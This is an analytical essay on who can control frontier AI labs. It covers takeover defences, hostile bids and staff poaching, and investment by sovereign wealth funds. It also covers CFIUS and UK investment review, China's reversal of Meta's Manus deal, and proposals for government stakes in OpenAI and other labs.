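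A bidder couldn't easily rewrite a charter, because in Delaware shareholders generally vote on an amendment only after the board proposes it. The people already in control are more likely to loosen the rules. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors could then get weaker safeguards without a bid.

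Lawsuits can delay a company and embarrass its leaders, as Musk's did, but courts very rarely give the person suing control of the company. They usually award damages or block a transaction. SpaceX's arbitration rules would make even those remedies harder to get.

The labs' defences are weakest against a bidder hiring away their staff, because no board, founder or trustee has to approve a resignation. Scaling up Microsoft's 2023 estimate of the cost of hiring OpenAI's team in line with valuations gives a current cost of roughly $360 billion for everyone at OpenAI and $320 billion for everyone at Anthropic. These figures are rough because both labs have grown and their employees might not move whatever they were offered.

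The bidder would also get only the people, not the lab's existing model weights. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 to follow their chief executive, whereas a hostile bidder would be asking staff to leave their chief executive behind. The approach would work much better if the bidder won over the lab's leaders first.

### Why the lack of successful bids proves little

Hostile bids for companies that develop AI models appear to be rare, and Musk's is the most prominent. Other buyers have hired a lab's staff after it refused to sell. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab. Sutskever turned Meta down, and Meta then hired the lab's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Meta's approach was private, not a hostile bid, but Sutskever's refusal to sell didn't keep the team together.

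The failure of Musk's bid for OpenAI is weak evidence about how the next hostile bid would end. Even if nine in ten hostile bids succeeded, any single bid would have a 10% chance of failing. Musk's offer also tested a nonprofit's right to refuse, whereas no hostile bidder has yet tested the special shares at Anthropic and SpaceX.

The labs have had little exposure to takeovers in any case. Most were private companies or units of larger ones, so an outsider couldn't buy their shares on an exchange. By early December 2026, SpaceX had been listed for about six months and Anthropic for about two weeks. The defences may have looked strong enough to deter potential bidders, which would be evidence that they work. But the companies rich enough to bid could also get much of what they wanted by investing, signing a cloud contract or hiring a team, and they may bid if those options become less attractive.

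### What strong defences cost

The threat of a takeover normally puts pressure on managers. If they run a company badly, its shares become cheap, and someone can buy the company and replace them. Takeover defences reduce that pressure, protecting incompetent managers as well as principled ones.

*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that SpaceX's governance should worry even investors who think Musk is the best person to run the company. He may know how to make SpaceX as valuable as possible, but he might not share that value fairly with them. Corporate rules usually limit how much insiders can take, but the article says SpaceX's charter and its incorporation in Texas would give him wide freedom to divide the value as he likes. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), which represents pension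 funds and other large shareholders, also objected before the IPO, warning that buyers of ordinary shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew.

People appointed to protect a mission can also do damage when nobody can remove them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, over Unilever's objections.

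Boycotts followed, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of its market value within months, according to Gioino. The dispute probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Unilever's shares also dropped in January 2022 after news of its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Their failure is a stronger part of the comparison than the fall in Unilever's value.

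Before the IPO, Fried saw it as a strength of Anthropic's structure that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. But a bidder with unlimited money could have bought shares towards that supermajority, so the same rule that kept the trustees accountable could also have helped a hostile buyer remove them. Giving the founders a majority of the general vote makes a takeover much harder, but leaves outside investors with little power over trustees who do their job badly.

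The defences would work just as well for leaders who started taking reckless risks, because a more cautious buyer couldn't force them out, however much it was willing to pay. This may matter little in practice, since a buyer who has paid a trillion dollars for a lab will usually want to earn it back and has little reason to slow the lab down. With takeovers blocked, correcting reckless leaders depends on people already inside the lab's governance structure. Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's board. OpenAI's Foundation can replace the company's whole board, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on it. At SpaceX, Musk can't be voted out without his own votes.

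## State investors and governments that can block a sale

A government can block the sale of a lab even when the owners want to sell, no matter how much money the bidder has. Governments also supply some of the labs' money, mostly through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings from sources such as oil exports or foreign-currency reserves.

### Which states have invested

Singapore has two state investors, GIC and Temasek. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invests for Qatar, and MGX is a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi. Labs seldom disclose what each fund paid, so the table gives the size of the whole round.

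| Round | Total raised | State-backed investors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | MGX |
| xAI, December 2024 | $6 billion | MGX, QIA, Oman Investment Authority |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | GIC, QIA |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | GIC, MGX, Temasek |

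Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, is an exception to the secrecy about amounts. It said it had put $3 billion into xAI.

GIC has had the most prominent role at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) named it joint leader of the February round, with MGX among the co-leads, and in May Anthropic (2026) listed GIC as a co-lead. Neither announcement mentions a board seat or other special right for a state fund. GIC planned to keep its investment after the IPO, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

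Like the labs' other outside investors, these funds have little formal power.

### Amodei's case for Gulf money

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company. But in July 2025 Wired published an internal message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He acknowledged that taking the money would probably enrich dictators, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

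Amodei distinguished between taking money from the region and building large data centres there. He opposed the data centres because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI hardware on its territory for military advantage. He expected investors to gain some soft power, since a company hoping for their money in the next round would find it harder to refuse them. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without conditions and to refuse any conditions investors asked for.

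Critics accused Amodei of hypocrisy because he had often warned about autocracies gaining power through AI. His distinction addresses part of this criticism, since a shareholder with no access to the technology can't use it against anyone, but it doesn't address the objection to enriching autocratic rulers. A fund that invested $1 billion in Anthropic's February round, at a valuation of $380 billion, owned about 0.26% of the company. Anthropic was worth $900 billion just before the new money arrived in May, so that stake had grown to roughly $2.4 billion in under four months.

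This kind of soft power resembles the staged financing Weiss describes. The risk was greatest while Anthropic kept returning to the same investors. It raised three funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, and GIC invested in all of them. Since the IPO, Anthropic has had enough cash to refuse any one fund.

### Influence through power and land

A state that hosts a lab's data centre has more direct leverage over the lab than a state that owns 1% of its shares. The host can delay permits, raise the price of electricity or cut the supply, and its police can enter the building. A data centre that serves customers also needs a copy of the model's weights, so the lab has to rely on both its encryption and the host state to keep them secure.

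OpenAI has accepted this kind of dependence in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 it announced plans for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 would build. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, so the same official oversees the cluster's builder and one of OpenAI's investors. xAI and Humain likewise announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia a few months before Humain invested in xAI.

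The host's leverage has limits. Advanced American chips need export licences to reach the Gulf, so the US government can restrict what such a site contains, and a host that cut off one lab would frighten away others. The lab can also train its models elsewhere and use the foreign site only to serve customers. In a dispute it would then lose capacity and revenue but could still build its next model.

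### How CFIUS decides whether an investment counts

CFIUS, the Treasury-led committee that vets foreign purchases of American businesses, can also review some smaller investments. It first asks whether the investor is foreign and the target is an American business. An investment firm in New York counts as foreign if a foreign state controls it.

CFIUS then asks whether the deal would give the investor control. It defines control as the power to decide important matters at the company, such as selling its main assets or dismissing senior managers, whether or not the investor uses that power. The power can come from votes, board seats, a special share or a contract, so no particular percentage determines control. But a stake of 10% or less of the votes does not count as control if the investor holds it purely as a passive investment.

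A deal without control can still fall under CFIUS if the company works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also receive at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate someone to either
- a role, other than voting its shares, in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

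A frontier lab would probably qualify for its data alone, since millions of people discuss their health and finances with chatbots. Its models may also qualify as critical technology, which mostly means technology under certain export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, the first time it had applied them to AI models rather than hardware.

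| A foreign state fund's deal with a US lab | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| 0.5% of the shares, with no other rights | No |
| 0.5% of the shares and a board observer | Yes, because of the observer |
| 3% of the shares and a contractual right to dismiss the chief executive | Yes, because this is probably control |
| No shares, but a lease on a data centre in the fund's home country | No, though export controls may apply |

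If CFIUS has jurisdiction, it assesses whether the investor has the intention and ability to do harm, what weaknesses in the business the investor could exploit, and how serious the consequences would be. A review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. CFIUS can clear the deal or negotiate conditions, such as keeping the investor's staff away from the model weights. Only the president can block a deal, normally within 15 days of receiving the case. Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can examine a deal that nobody reported, and the president can order the owners to undo it years later.

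This power also applies to hostile bids. In 2018 Broadcom, then based in Singapore, was trying to replace the directors of the American chip designer Qualcomm so it could buy the company for $117 billion. CFIUS made Qualcomm postpone its shareholder meeting, and President Trump blocked the bid before shareholders could vote on Broadcom's candidates.

CFIUS is well suited to stopping a foreign state from buying a lab or seeing its research. It can do much less when a passive fund hints that it might not join the next funding round, because the hint gives the fund no new right for CFIUS to review. CFIUS also has no authority over American buyers, even reckless ones.

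### Britain's wider net

The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, relies more on fixed thresholds. In certain sensitive fields, including AI, a buyer must notify the government before its share of a company's stock or votes passes 25%, 50% or 75%. If it completes the purchase without approval, the deal is void. Ministers can also call in smaller deals for review if they give the buyer material influence over a company.

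Unlike CFIUS, the British government can use its Act against domestic buyers. It can also review purchases and licences of individual assets, including software and know-how. The first deal it blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence for a Chinese company to use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. Ministers could therefore examine a licence to a British lab's model weights even if no shares changed hands. Competition authorities have struggled to apply merger law to such licences. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, eight years before the Act took effect.

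### How China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus

The clearest case of a state undoing an AI acquisition involves Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and raised $75 million in 2025 in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore, which helped it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

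Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds.

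By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product. The founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since Meta bought it. Its three founders were back in charge by September. The final ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent, the Chinese technology company, was being discussed as the largest shareholder, according to *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026).

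Manus had moved to satisfy one government's rules, but it still lost its buyer because of another government's rules. Registering in Singapore did not protect it, probably because both sides of the deal still had a lot to lose in China. Manus's founders are Chinese, and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, although its social networks don't operate there. That revenue was roughly nine times what Meta paid for Manus.

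China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal of Meta's acquisition rare. Manus was easier to separate from its buyer than a frontier lab would be, because it had been part of Meta for only a few months, its founders wanted it back, and it relied heavily on other companies' models. Even so, Meta's engineers could not return what they had learned from its staff. If a buyer had already copied a frontier lab's weights, an order to sell the lab would work only if someone could verify that the buyer had deleted every copy.

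### State shareholders in Chinese developers

The Chinese state owns parts of several model developers, often through city governments. In March 2025 funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu AI, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The state-owned telephone company China Mobile has been the largest shareholder in iFlytek, a speech and language AI company, with a stake of about 10%. Local governments usually want jobs and a technology industry in return, so these stakes aren't evidence that Beijing directs the research.

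A much smaller stake can bring more control. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok's Chinese counterpart and develops the Doubao models. The purchase gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. People often call a small holding with special powers like this a golden share.

The Chinese government can block a model's public release without owning shares in the company that made it. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. This rule applied to DeepSeek in 2025, even though the company had no known state shareholder.

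### From Intel to OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government converted about $8.9 billion of grants, most of them under the CHIPS Act, into a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 a share. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, which made the stake worth more than $40 billion.

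That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its valuation at the time, and $62.5 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

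Trump had said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Altman later said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" but did not say which parts were wrong, Smillie (2026) reported. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

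The talks have not led to any known government stake in a frontier lab. The Intel deal is an imperfect precedent because Congress had already provided the grants that the government converted into shares. According to Axios, a deal with the labs would probably need a new act of Congress.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger transfer in June 2026, in a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in stock. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a fund worth about $7 trillion could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, and a seven-member commission would vote its shares. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

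### Would public ownership check the labs?

Sanders argues that a handful of people now decide how AI develops, and that voting shares would let the public block harmful decisions. His argument also has an economic basis. A venture fund can profit from a release that harms people who have no stake in the fund, but if the whole population owned the fund, the people harmed would be among its owners.

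Under the labs' present charters, a public fund with half of the shares would have less than half of the control. If the fund held half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would have about 25% of the general vote. If SpaceX doubled its share count by issuing one-vote shares to the fund, Musk would still have about 65% of the votes. At OpenAI, the fund would have no say in choosing the directors.

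*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, calls for the government to have equal representation on each company's board. With half the seats, the government's directors could block a proposal but not pass one on their own. Managers ordinarily decide when to release a model, so these directors might be unable to stop a release unless the law also required the board's approval.

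The government can already delay models without owning shares, so a small stake would add little to its power to do so. Less than a week before news of the 5% proposal, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Tom's Hardware also reported that Anthropic's two export-controlled models were unavailable worldwide for most of June.

However, it would give the government a financial reason to approve releases. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper at the July valuation, which is a small amount in the federal budget. Under Sanders's plan, a 10% fall across all the companies would cost the fund $700 billion and could reduce everyone's dividend by about $100 a year, which voters would notice. The public would also share any harm from a dangerous model, but that harm would be less certain than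 a yearly dividend.

Another objection is that public ownership could concentrate power in one office. Davidson and colleagues warn that heads of state, as well as company founders, could use AI to stage a coup. Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate the commissioners who vote shares in all the largest AI companies. The president would have to choose from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominees. Those safeguards would matter much less if a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to cooperate.

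A government that owned part of only one lab could also harm its rivals, because it would have a reason to favour that lab when awarding contracts or approving models. Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce that problem, but none of the other companies had agreed to take part. Critics of Sanders's bill warn that it would put American developers at a disadvantage and push work abroad, according to Columbia Gorge News.

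A government veto without cash-flow rights would avoid the financial conflict of interest. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a golden share through the national security review. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters or transferring production abroad, but pays no dividends. A similar share in a frontier lab could cover the sale of its model weights or the removal of its safety board. The president would gain nothing financially from approving a risky release, but would have another way to pressure the lab for political reasons.
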